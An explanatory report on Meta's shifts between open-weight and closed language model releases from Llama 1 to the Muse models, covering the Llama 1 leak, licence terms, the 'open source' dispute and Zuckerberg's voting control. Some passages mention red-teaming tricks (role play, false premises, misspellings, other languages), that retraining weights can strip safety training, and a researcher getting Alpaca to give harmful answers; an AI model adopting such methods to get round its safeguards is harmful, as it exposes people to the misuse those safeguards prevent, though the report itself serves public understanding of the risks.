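# Meta's Open and Closed AI Models and Mark Zuckerberg's Voting Control

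## What do open and closed mean for an AI model, and what is founder control?

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops large language models, which are AI systems that take in text, and in recent versions images and sound, and write replies. Between February 2023 and December 2026, the company changed its policy on who could have these models more than once. It offered the first, Llama 1, only to researchers, then let almost anyone download Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4. In April 2026 it kept its next model, Muse Spark, on its own computers, but it published a version of it in October 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded the company in 2004, was chief executive and chair of the board throughout this period. He held about 61% of the shareholder votes while owning about 13% of the shares.

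### Weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The program sets the order of the calculations, and the weights determine the output. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to make later predictions more accurate. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold nearly all of the model's abilities. A competent engineer can rewrite the program but would need the developer's data and a great deal of computing power to reproduce the weights.

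The weights are an ordinary computer file. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta published in August 2026, has 30 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 60 billion bytes, consistent with the figure of about 55 gigabytes of memory in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta's engineers then reduced each weight from sixteen bits to four and, with some other savings, got the model under 20 gigabytes, small enough to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card.

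Someone who has the file can use the model offline, so nothing they type reaches Meta. They can also alter the model. Hugging Face, whose website hosts a large share of all published models, tried this with Muse Glimmer. According to its *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough for a light form of retraining, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Retraining every weight takes eight such chips. Researchers can study the weights to work out how the model reaches its answers, and other companies can sell access to the model. Seven outside platforms, including Groq and Together AI, offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta published its weights in October 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

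The user of a closed model can do none of this. They send requests to computers that the developer controls and receive answers. The developer sets the price, can screen and record the requests, and can replace or retire the model. Some developers have let paying customers adjust a closed model, but the developer keeps the adjusted copy.

Permission to download a model is less useful to people who cannot run it. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for any one token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). Fernandez (2026) explains in *Muse Spark Open* that this is because the relevant layers each contain 256 blocks of weights and each token passes through 8 of them. That reduces calculation, but the machine still has to hold the whole model. Meta's solution was a pair of Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Fernandez noted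 that on 21 October buyers were still waiting for those machines and did not know the final price. For most people, the practical way to use the model is to rent it from a hosting company.

Meta cannot take back a model once it has published it, because every download is a complete copy that works without contacting Meta. The company can remove the file from its page and put harsher terms on its next model, but it cannot disable the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. Meta can sue people who break the licence if it can find them.

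Safety measures have the same weakness. The operator of a closed model can add filters that check requests and replies, and can tighten them when a new kind of abuse appears. Someone running the weights on their own computer can leave the filters out. Meta's engineers gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming tools, says the training is meant to protect it "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Such training makes casual misuse harder, but it protects much less against someone prepared to retrain the weights, since retraining can also remove the model's tendency to refuse.

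A company can therefore open a closed model at any time, but it can't close a model once it has opened it. When people say that Meta closed its models in 2026, they mean that it withheld a new one. Llama 3 and Llama 4 remained listed on Meta's developer website.

This permanence is partly why the choice is contentious. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, reports the usual arguments. Supporters of open release expect it to widen access, speed up innovation and let outsiders check a model for faults. Critics fear that it gives a powerful tool to people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. Another objection is commercial, since rivals can copy or adapt what the developer paid to build.

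### The steps between closed and open

A developer has several options between total secrecy and giving a model away, and Meta has tried nearly all of them.

A model is most closed when the developer uses it only inside its own products. Muse Spark came close to this at its launch in April 2026. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Meta set up in 2025 under Alexandr Wang. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the model powered the assistant in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website, and that Meta offered a private preview to a few selected partners. Kahn judged this more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any customer could build on.

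Those rivals sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The customer pays by the amount of text, and the weights stay with the developer. Meta did the same in July 2026 with Muse Spark 1.1, the first model on its new Model API, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Prices can be very low. Muse Ember, a small model from November 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

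In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of Llama 1 to researchers who applied for them, approving each case individually and allowing only non-commercial use. It is hard to say whether this is more open than a paid interface, because approved researchers get the whole model and can study its inner workings, while a paid interface gives far more people less access. The risk to the developer also differs, because once it shares the weights, keeping them secret depends on every recipient.

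Further along, anyone who accepts the developer's own licence may download the weights. The licence can rule out certain uses or customers. Meta released Llama 2, 3 and 4 this way, as well as Muse Spark Open, whose Muse Model License has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free.

Meta's least restrictive release, Muse Glimmer, uses Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that software developers have used since 2004. It lets anyone use, change and sell the work, and they have to do little more than keep the legal notices and mark the files they change.

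### Why "open-weight" and "open source" differ

The term "open source" comes from ordinary software. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the definition that most of the industry recognises. Under this definition, anyone must be able to read, change and share the source code, and the licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of use. A licence that excludes some companies or forbids some purposes does not meet the definition.

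Open source is harder to define for AI models because their weights are not source code in the usual sense. Training produces the weights, and a person can learn about as much from reading them as from reading the ones and zeros of a finished program. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. It requires the weights, the code that trained and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, which some open-source advocates thought too lenient.

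Meta has used the phrase more loosely. It called the Llama models open source, but Nolan noted that many people argue they don't meet the strict definition, and the Initiative agrees. Fernandez makes the same point about Muse Spark Open, which has Meta's own licence rather than one the Initiative recognises. The PyTorch team at Meta nevertheless recommended the model as "a top open source choice for safety".

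It is less clear whether Muse Glimmer is open source. The Initiative approves its licence, Apache 2.0, and Hugging Face and SiliconANGLE call the model open source. But a licence covers only what the developer publishes, and the Initiative's definition for AI also concerns the training code and data. Meta trained Glimmer on material generated by its closed Muse Spark models, so an outsider could not have rebuilt it from scratch with published models alone. The term "open-weight" avoids this dispute because it means only that anyone may download the model's weights.

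### Meta's releases from 2023 to 2026

Meta's main language models came out in this order:

| Date | Model | Who could get it | Licence type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February 2023 | Llama 1 | Researchers whom Meta approved | Research only, non-commercial |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone who accepted the terms | Meta's own, restrictive |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Anyone who accepted the terms | Meta's own, restrictive |
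| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone who accepted the terms | Meta's own, restrictive |
| September and December 2024 | Llama 3.2 and 3.3 | Anyone who accepted the terms, but no EU licence for the versions that read images | Meta's own, restrictive |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 | Anyone outside the EU who accepted the terms | Meta's own, restrictive |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Users of Meta's products; a few partners in a private preview | Closed |
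| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Customers of the paid API | Closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Customers of the paid API and users of Muse Code, Meta's programming assistant | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone | Apache 2.0, permissive |
| By 12 October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Customers of the paid API | Closed |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Wonder: API customers and Muse Code users; Wonder Full: Muse Code subscribers | Closed |
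| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who accepted the terms | Meta's own, restrictive |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | Customers of the paid API and users of Muse Code | Closed |

From July 2023 until April 2026, people could always download the best of the main language models Meta had released. That changed with Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as Meta's first AI model without open weights, but Meta never opened Llama 1 to the general public, and in 2023 it withheld Voicebox, a speech generator, because of the risk of misuse.

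In October 2026, Meta resumed publishing large models but held back its most capable ones. It published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Willison (2026) had covered in August as a coding-focused update in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. Three days before that release, Meta had launched the stronger Muse Wonder series, which it calls "our most capable models" in *Muse Wonder* (2026), but it did not publish those weights. If a reversal means a change in whether Meta publishes its most capable model, April 2026 counts as one and October 2026 counts only in part.

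Meta closes its strongest systems, but it has also closed Muse Ember, which it describes as the smallest Muse model. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) finds no mention of open weights on Meta's page and notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists the model as proprietary.

### Who decides in a company

Shareholders in an American corporation elect the directors, in Meta's case every year, and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. The directors form the board, which appoints the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and has a legal duty to oversee the company. The chief executive makes or delegates most other decisions, normally including the release of a product. The board can dismiss a chief executive who defies it, and shareholders can vote out directors who disappoint them. A dual-class share structure weakens the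 shareholders' check on directors. Meta's publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class B shares, nearly all of which Zuckerberg holds, carry ten. Founder control means that a founder has enough ten-vote shares to outvote everyone else, even while owning a small part of the company, and can therefore choose the directors whose job is to supervise him.

Zuckerberg's positions therefore gave him different powers over a model release. As chief executive, he could tell staff to publish or withhold the weights. As chair, he could influence what the board discussed. As the holder of most of the votes, he could replace directors who opposed him. Many chief executives who own few shares have the authority to decide on a product, and some also chair their boards. If that authority was enough to publish Llama 2, withhold Muse Spark and then publish a version of it, Zuckerberg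 did not need his votes for any of those decisions, though they may have spared him trouble afterwards. If directors or investors would otherwise have stopped him, the votes mattered a great deal. Competition might also have pushed any chief executive of Meta towards the same choices, whoever held the shares.

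## How did Llama go from researchers only to a public download in 2023?

Meta announced Llama 1 on 24 February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Llama 1 was a set of base models rather than a chatbot. Base models continue whatever text a user types but have had almost no training in following instructions. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The team trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

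Touvron and colleagues wanted models that were cheap to run. Earlier research had found the best model size for a fixed training budget, but a developer trains a model once and then pays for computing every time someone uses it. The team reasoned that a small model trained for longer could cost less overall. The earlier research recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights, yet the team's 7-billion-weight model was still improving after 1 trillion. Training was expensive, since the largest model needed 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips for about 21 days, but the 13-billion-weight model could run on a single chip.

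The paper compares the models with older and larger ones on standard tests. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| Test | GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | Llama 1 (13 billion) | Llama 1 (65 billion) | PaLM (540 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 43.9 | 46.9 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a passage continues | 78.9 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
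| PIQA: everyday physical reasoning | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| WinoGrande: working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| NaturalQuestions: factual questions, after 64 examples | 29.9 | 31.9 | 39.9 | 39.6 |

Meta had roughly matched GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with less than a tenth of the parameters, but it had not caught up with OpenAI's newer work. Brief training in following instructions raised the 65-billion-parameter model's MMLU score to 68.9, compared with 77.4 for a later OpenAI model.

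About four-fifths of the training data came from scrapes of the public web, and the rest from computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Touvron and colleagues stressed that all of it was publicly available and therefore "compatible with open-sourcing". "Publicly available" meant only that anyone could download the data. Books3, one of the book collections, included many copyrighted works without their authors' permission, and some of those authors later sued Meta.

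In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would consider applications for access to the weights case by case from academics, government and civil society bodies, and industrial research laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. Meta said these conditions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter about the reason for the limits on Llama 1. He recalled the abuse Meta had received the last time it made a language model available to everyone, according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024). In November 2022, Meta had published Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and let the public try it. Galactica invented references and wrote confident nonsense about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days.

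### The leak

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights as a torrent on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Everyone who downloads a torrent also shares pieces of it with others, so there is no central copy to remove.

In an interview dated 6 March, Shawn Presser (2023), an independent researcher who posts as shawwn and had compiled the Books3 dataset, said the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours. While it downloaded, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the link that Meta had sent to whoever leaked the model, and it still worked. Presser publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Ninety minutes after deciding to fight back, Presser had put a complete copy of the model on a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads and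 had changed a download script to point to it.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but said the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked the code-hosting site GitHub to cut off access to Presser's download script on copyright grounds. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories because other users had copied the original. This made the weights a little harder to find, but did not affect the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded.

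Programmers soon made the model much easier to run. On 10 March the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run Llama 1 on an Apple laptop. It stored each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which cut the smallest model's file from about 13 gigabytes to under 4. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* noted that by 14 March people had Llama 1 running on an old Pixel 5 phone at about one second per token. In June Zuckerberg said that outsiders' more efficient code had also let Meta run its own versions on much less computing power.

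*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University, dealt with the other obstacle, that Llama 1 did not reliably follow instructions. The researchers started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 more for less than $500. They then retrained the smallest Llama 1 model on these examples, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five students on the project preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

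That near tie made Alpaca famous, but 179 judgements by the people who built the model are weak evidence that it was as good as OpenAI's. It also made many mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The price was the more important result, though it left out what Meta had spent on training Llama 1, because anyone with the weights could start from there. A former Stanford student, Eric J. Wang, soon published Alpaca-LoRA, which retrained only a small add-on. It could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

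The Stanford team took down its public demonstration, citing hosting costs and its weak content filters. A researcher at the university had got the system to explain how to dispose of a body and to write racist material, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. In a private chat, the researcher compared distributing the system publicly to leaving a grenade in a grocery store.

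Stanford had Meta's permission to use the weights, so it could have built Alpaca without the leak, though people often list Alpaca among the leak's products. The leak let many more people repeat Stanford's method without applying to Meta.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg as the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They accepted that open models could help outsiders find faults and keep a few companies from dominating AI, but complained that Meta had let a powerful model spread without seriously assessing the risks. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have expected the weights to get out, since it had sent them to many people with few safeguards.

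This was a strong point, because Meta had relied on the honesty of every recipient, and one dishonest recipient was enough to leak the model. The licence limited recipients to research, but people who had taken the model from 4chan had little reason to respect it. Some of the senators' other evidence was weaker. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message posing as someone's son in need of money, while Llama 1 wrote it. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and Llama 1 was a base model, so the comparison mainly showed that Meta had not given Llama 1 similar training.

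The senators asked Meta to answer nine questions by 15 June. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to trace the copies, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API instead. They also asked whether Meta had trained the model on posts from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

Meta does not appear to have published a formal reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but that week he told a company meeting that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". The same article quoted several critics of the letter. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, considered the risk acceptable because Llama 1 was smaller and less capable than the best closed models. He also pointed out that a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published Falcon, a better model with 40 billion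 weights, so the spread of such models no longer depended on Meta.

A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report by The Information that Meta was preparing to allow commercial use of the next Llama.

### Llama 2

Meta published Llama 2 for "research and commercial use" on 18 July 2023 (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). It came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The largest scored 68.9 on MMLU, close to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (70.0) but well below GPT-4 (86.4). Users still had to fill in a form and accept the terms, but Meta no longer judged whether their research deserved access.

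Microsoft was Meta's "preferred partner" for the launch. It offered Llama 2 to customers of Azure, its cloud computing service, and helped make the model run on Windows. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, whose models it sold, so it now earned money from both a closed model and an open-weight rival. Llama 2 was also available through Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face.

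Each size came as a base model and as a chat model. Meta used human ratings of answers to train the chat model to be more helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. In a submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit that October, Meta (2023) said employees, contractors and outside firms had tried to provoke harmful answers before the release, a practice known as red teaming. The testers covered crime, hateful content and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice, and used tricks such as role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English. They also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta described those findings as "marginal" and said it had dealt with them.

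Meta gave this account itself while governments were deciding how to regulate such models, but the testing did affect what it published. The company had trained a fourth Llama 2 model, with 34 billion weights, but held it back because there had not been enough time for red teaming. It never published that general-purpose version, although it released Code Llama, a programming model of the same size, in August.

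The largest public test came after the release, when more than 2,500 hackers at the DEF CON security conference in August attacked models from Meta and other companies. Meta could use the results for later models, but it could not correct the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. The chat version's training also did not protect the base models, which Meta had published alongside it.

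### What the Llama 2 licence allowed

The opening terms of the Llama 2 Community License let users run, copy, change and share the model anywhere in the world without paying Meta. Anyone who passed the model on had to include a copy of the license and keep Meta's notice. Users owned the changes they made, but Meta kept its rights in the original and gave no permission to use its trademarks.

If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release, it had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Few companies were that big, and Goldman describes the limit as aimed mainly at Meta's Big Tech competitors. Because the limit applied only to a company's size in June 2023, a start-up that grew past 700 million users later could keep using Llama 2. The clause therefore kept the largest existing companies from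 taking Meta's work for free, but didn't discourage new ones from using it.

Another clause barred users from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and models derived from it. A company therefore could not apply the Alpaca method by having Llama 2 write 52,000 sample answers and training its own separate model on them. OpenAI's terms already had a similar ban on building competing models, which was one reason the Stanford team had limited Alpaca to academic research. Meta would have had trouble enforcing its ban, because text produced on someone else's computer carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it.

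The use policy was part of the licence. It prohibited crimes such as terrorism, human trafficking and fraud, as well as some lawful activities, including military work and operating critical infrastructure. Users could not pass off the model's output as written by a person, and developers had to tell their customers about known dangers. Meta had to rely largely on people reporting violations to an email address it had set up.

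The remaining clauses protected Meta. It gave no warranty and accepted almost no liability. Users had to cover Meta's costs if someone else sued it over their use of the model. If a user sued Meta claiming that Llama 2 or its output infringed their intellectual property, their licence ended. Meta could also end the licence of anyone who broke the terms, who then had to delete the model. California law governed the agreement.

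### The dispute over "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source. Two days after the release, Stefano Maffulli, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, published an objection. He welcomed the wider access but pointed out that the 700-million limit excluded some users and the use policy excluded some fields of use, both of which the Initiative's definition of open source forbids.

The argument was still going in October 2024, when the Initiative published its definition for AI. According to Goldman, the Initiative accused Meta of "confusing" users and "polluting" the term, and noted that Google and Microsoft had switched to "open weights". Meta had not supplied the information about Llama 2's training data that the new definition required. The Linux Foundation, which supports many of the largest open-source projects, drew up its own definition. Fortune (2024) reported that this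 definition also called for information about the data and for everyone to be free to reuse and improve the model.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music. He told Goldman that only a few scientific and low-performing models would meet the definition, and that nobody owned the words "open source".

Clegg had a point about training data, which hardly any developer of a leading model disclosed. But Maffulli had originally objected to the licence, which Meta could have loosened without revealing anything about its data. Falcon's developers had put their model under the Apache 2.0 licence in May 2023, before Llama 2 came out. Meta chose stricter terms because it wanted to keep some control over rivals and harmful uses, but it also wanted the good reputation that "open source" has among programmers.

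### Did the leak cause the opening?

The story of 2023 is often told as an accident, in which Meta tried to restrict Llama, lost control of it, and then decided to give the next version away. Some of the people involved partly support this account. LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders, and Clegg recalled that the attempt to keep Llama 1 restricted "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". Researchers and developers wrote to Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging them to open the next version. The leaders then debated the question in weekly calls, and by midsummer Zuckerberg had decided to go ahead.

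The leak probably affected the decision. It showed Meta what outsiders could do with a good model, including work that cut Meta's costs. It also made the middle option look worse, since restricted downloads had brought Meta much of the risk of open release and less of the benefit. But LeCun had wanted openness all along, and both men were speaking in late 2024, when Llama was a success and they had reason to present the change as a response to public enthusiasm.

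The New York Times (2023), citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that Meta's researchers in Paris had wanted to release the future Llama 1 as open source even before its launch and later leak, but that the legal and policy teams objected. Restricted access therefore looks like a compromise between the two sides. Meta also saw demand through its own application process. It gave about 4,000 researchers access and received more than 100,000 requests, though some of these may have come after the leak.

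Meta's earlier practices support the same conclusion. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the company would publish its work, and Zuckerberg assured him that it already published its software. Meta's researchers later created PyTorch, which became an industry-standard programming tool for building AI models. In 2022 Meta published most sizes of OPT, a family of language models modelled on GPT-3, and offered the largest to researchers on request. When Meta launched Llama 1, before it leaked, Zuckerberg said that the company was "committed to this open model of research", as quoted in BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023).

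But this record does not prove that Llama 2 would have been open anyway. Most of the earlier work was either a tool for programmers or a model for researchers. Meta told the British government that it had released more than a thousand models and frameworks under non-commercial licences. Letting businesses build products on its best language model was a larger step. In June 2023, Zuckerberg was still saying publicly that Meta had not decided how to release the next version.

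After the leak, Meta still had to choose a commercial release, because Llama 1 remained under a non-commercial licence, which Zuckerberg said reputable companies had generally respected. According to Meta's documentation, training of its successor, Llama 2, began in January 2023, before the torrent appeared. Meta could have kept Llama 2 on its own computers and sold access to it, as OpenAI did with its models, and the leak might even have been a good argument for doing so. The leak probably strengthened the case of people who already wanted openness and brought the decision forward.

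## Why did Meta keep publishing its best models through Llama 3 and Llama 4?

In 2024 Meta expected to gain more from other people using Llama than from charging them for it. Its money came from advertising, it was still catching up with OpenAI, and it wanted the industry to build tools and chips around its model instead of a rival's. Zuckerberg gave these reasons in a public letter that July, and others about safety and the concentration of power. But he never promised to publish every model, and Meta soon withheld some.

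### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Meta released the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on 18 April 2024. In its announcement, Meta (2024) said it wanted to build open models as good as the best proprietary ones. It trained them on more than 15 trillion tokens, seven times as many as Llama 2. Meta gave the smaller model 75 times the recommended amount of training, having also exceeded the recommendation with Llama 1, and the model was still improving. Zuckerberg said in an interview that month that the larger model could have kept learning too, but Meta wanted the chips for early work on Llama 4.

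The largest model, with 405 billion weights, was still in training. Meta published it on 23 July as part of Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, reports that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as the largest Llama 2. That figure follows from a common rule of thumb of about six operations per weight per token: 6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens. Training used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta also produced a version that stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which reduced the file to about 405 gigabytes, so the model could run on a single server with eight data-centre chips.

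The Llama team compared the model with the leading closed models of mid-2024. The scores below, in per cent, are now of historical interest only, since developers have long since replaced all four models:

| Test | Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU: exam questions | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
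| MATH: competition mathematics | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval: writing short programs | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MGSM: school mathematics in several languages | 91.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 91.6 |

Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4 on fourteen of the sixteen tests the team listed, and GPT-4o on nine. Many of the margins were under one point, and it trailed Claude by eight points on the hardest science questions. Still, Llama 2 had trailed GPT-4 by more than 17 points on MMLU a year earlier, and Meta was now giving away a model close to those its competitors sold.

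### How the licence changed

The Llama 3 licence kept the Llama 2 ban on using the model or its output to improve other language models. Meta dropped the ban three months later, with Llama 3.1. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows the whole clause struck out. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) advertised the newly permitted use as a main attraction of the 405-billion-weight model. Few companies could afford to run such a large model for their customers, but many could use it for a few weeks to write training examples for a smaller, cheaper one, much as the Stanford team had done with an OpenAI model in 2023.

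In return, Meta wanted publicity. Anyone who trained a model on Llama's output and distributed that model had to start its name with "Llama", even if it contained none of Meta's weights. Nvidia complied when it released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B in October 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek retrained a Llama model in January 2025 but put "Llama" near the end of its name, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

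The 700-million-user limit stayed, but Meta now counted users at the release date of each new version. A company that had outgrown the limit since 2023 could keep using Llama 2 but needed Meta's permission for Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg explained the limit on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, saying that Meta did not want to stop the big cloud companies from using Llama, but that it should get a share of the revenue if they were going to resell it. He did not know how much that would bring in.

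Meta kept calling the models open source in its announcements. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, however, Meta answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying that it licenses them under "a bespoke commercial license".

### "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward"

Zuckerberg published his letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on the day Llama 3.1 came out. He began with Unix, an operating system that several computer companies had each developed in their own closed versions. Linux, which anyone could use and change, eventually displaced most of those versions because so many people improved it. He expected AI to develop the same way, with Llama in the role of Linux.

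His most personal argument concerned Apple. Meta's apps reach most people through phones that Apple and Google control, and Zuckerberg resented Apple's fees and its power to block features. He had also complained about this on the podcast, and he feared that a few companies with closed AI models would soon be able to dictate what everyone else could build. This is a good reason for Meta to have its own model but a weaker reason to publish it, because a company that owns a good model doesn't depend on a supplier, whether or not outsiders can download the model.

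Zuckerberg argued that Llama would fall behind if Meta were its only user. He wanted other companies to write software for it, design chips that ran it well and connect it to their products, and they would do this only for a model they could rely on. He wrote that Llama had to be competitive, efficient and open generation after generation to become the standard. This argument came closest to a commitment to keep publishing, since developers who built on Llama were counting on the next version. But it was a commercial argument, and it depended on Llama having a realistic chance of becoming the standard.

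He also expected openness to lower Meta's costs. Meta had published its designs for servers and data centres through the Open Compute Project, and when other companies adopted them, suppliers produced the parts in larger volumes and prices fell. Zuckerberg estimated that this saved Meta billions of dollars. On the podcast he applied the same reasoning to AI, saying that if Meta spent tens of billions of dollars or more and outsiders found a way to run models 10% more efficiently, Meta would save billions. llama.cpp had made that plausible. However, Meta could also learn from improvements that people made to other companies' open models, so it did not strictly need to publish its own.

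The letter's best-known argument was that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as Nolan quotes it, because Meta's business was not selling access to models. OpenAI, by contrast, could not have published GPT-4o without giving away its main product. The argument was true of Meta in 2024, but it no longer applied once Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026.

Zuckerberg added that publishing any one model gave away little, because the field was so competitive that rivals would have something similar. That reasoning works for a company that is level with its competitors or slightly behind. But in the same letter he predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. If that had happened, Meta would have had much more to lose by publishing them. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), sceptics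 thought Meta favoured openness because it had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model.

Zuckerberg's remaining arguments were about the public good. He wrote that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He considered them less likely to cause accidental harm because many people could inspect them, as with open-source software. To counter deliberate misuse, he expected governments and large institutions to use AI to hold back criminals, who would have less computing power. He also argued that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, because its spies could steal files small enough to fit on a thumb drive.

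Inspection works less well for models than for ordinary software. A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can usually identify the faulty line and send out a correction, but Meta cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When Patel said on the podcast that people could remove a model's safety training, Zuckerberg agreed that those acting in bad faith would try. He also thought a weak AI would usually fail to break into a system defended by a stronger one. When Patel asked whether the same was true of biological weapons, Zuckerberg said he did not know.

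Only the public-good reasons would have applied just as much after Meta's commercial interests changed. If concentrated AI is dangerous, it is still dangerous when the concentration benefits Meta. But none of the reasons amounted to an enforceable commitment. The letter was a statement of policy, and the licence covered only models that Meta had already released, so developers who trusted Zuckerberg's plan had a lasting right to use Llama 3.1 but no right to a successor.

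### The conditions Zuckerberg attached

In April, Zuckerberg had told the Dwarkesh Podcast, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would not publish a model if it became capable of something qualitatively different and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg would not name one, and said the test was whether Meta could mitigate a harmful behaviour once it appeared. He was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing models for the foreseeable future.

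He also set a commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would still give away a perfectly safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop, and he replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He said Meta published its infrastructure but not its products, such as the code for Instagram. He regarded Llama as infrastructure so far, but said the decision would be "trickier" if the model became more of the product, because Meta would then be turning its own product into a commodity.

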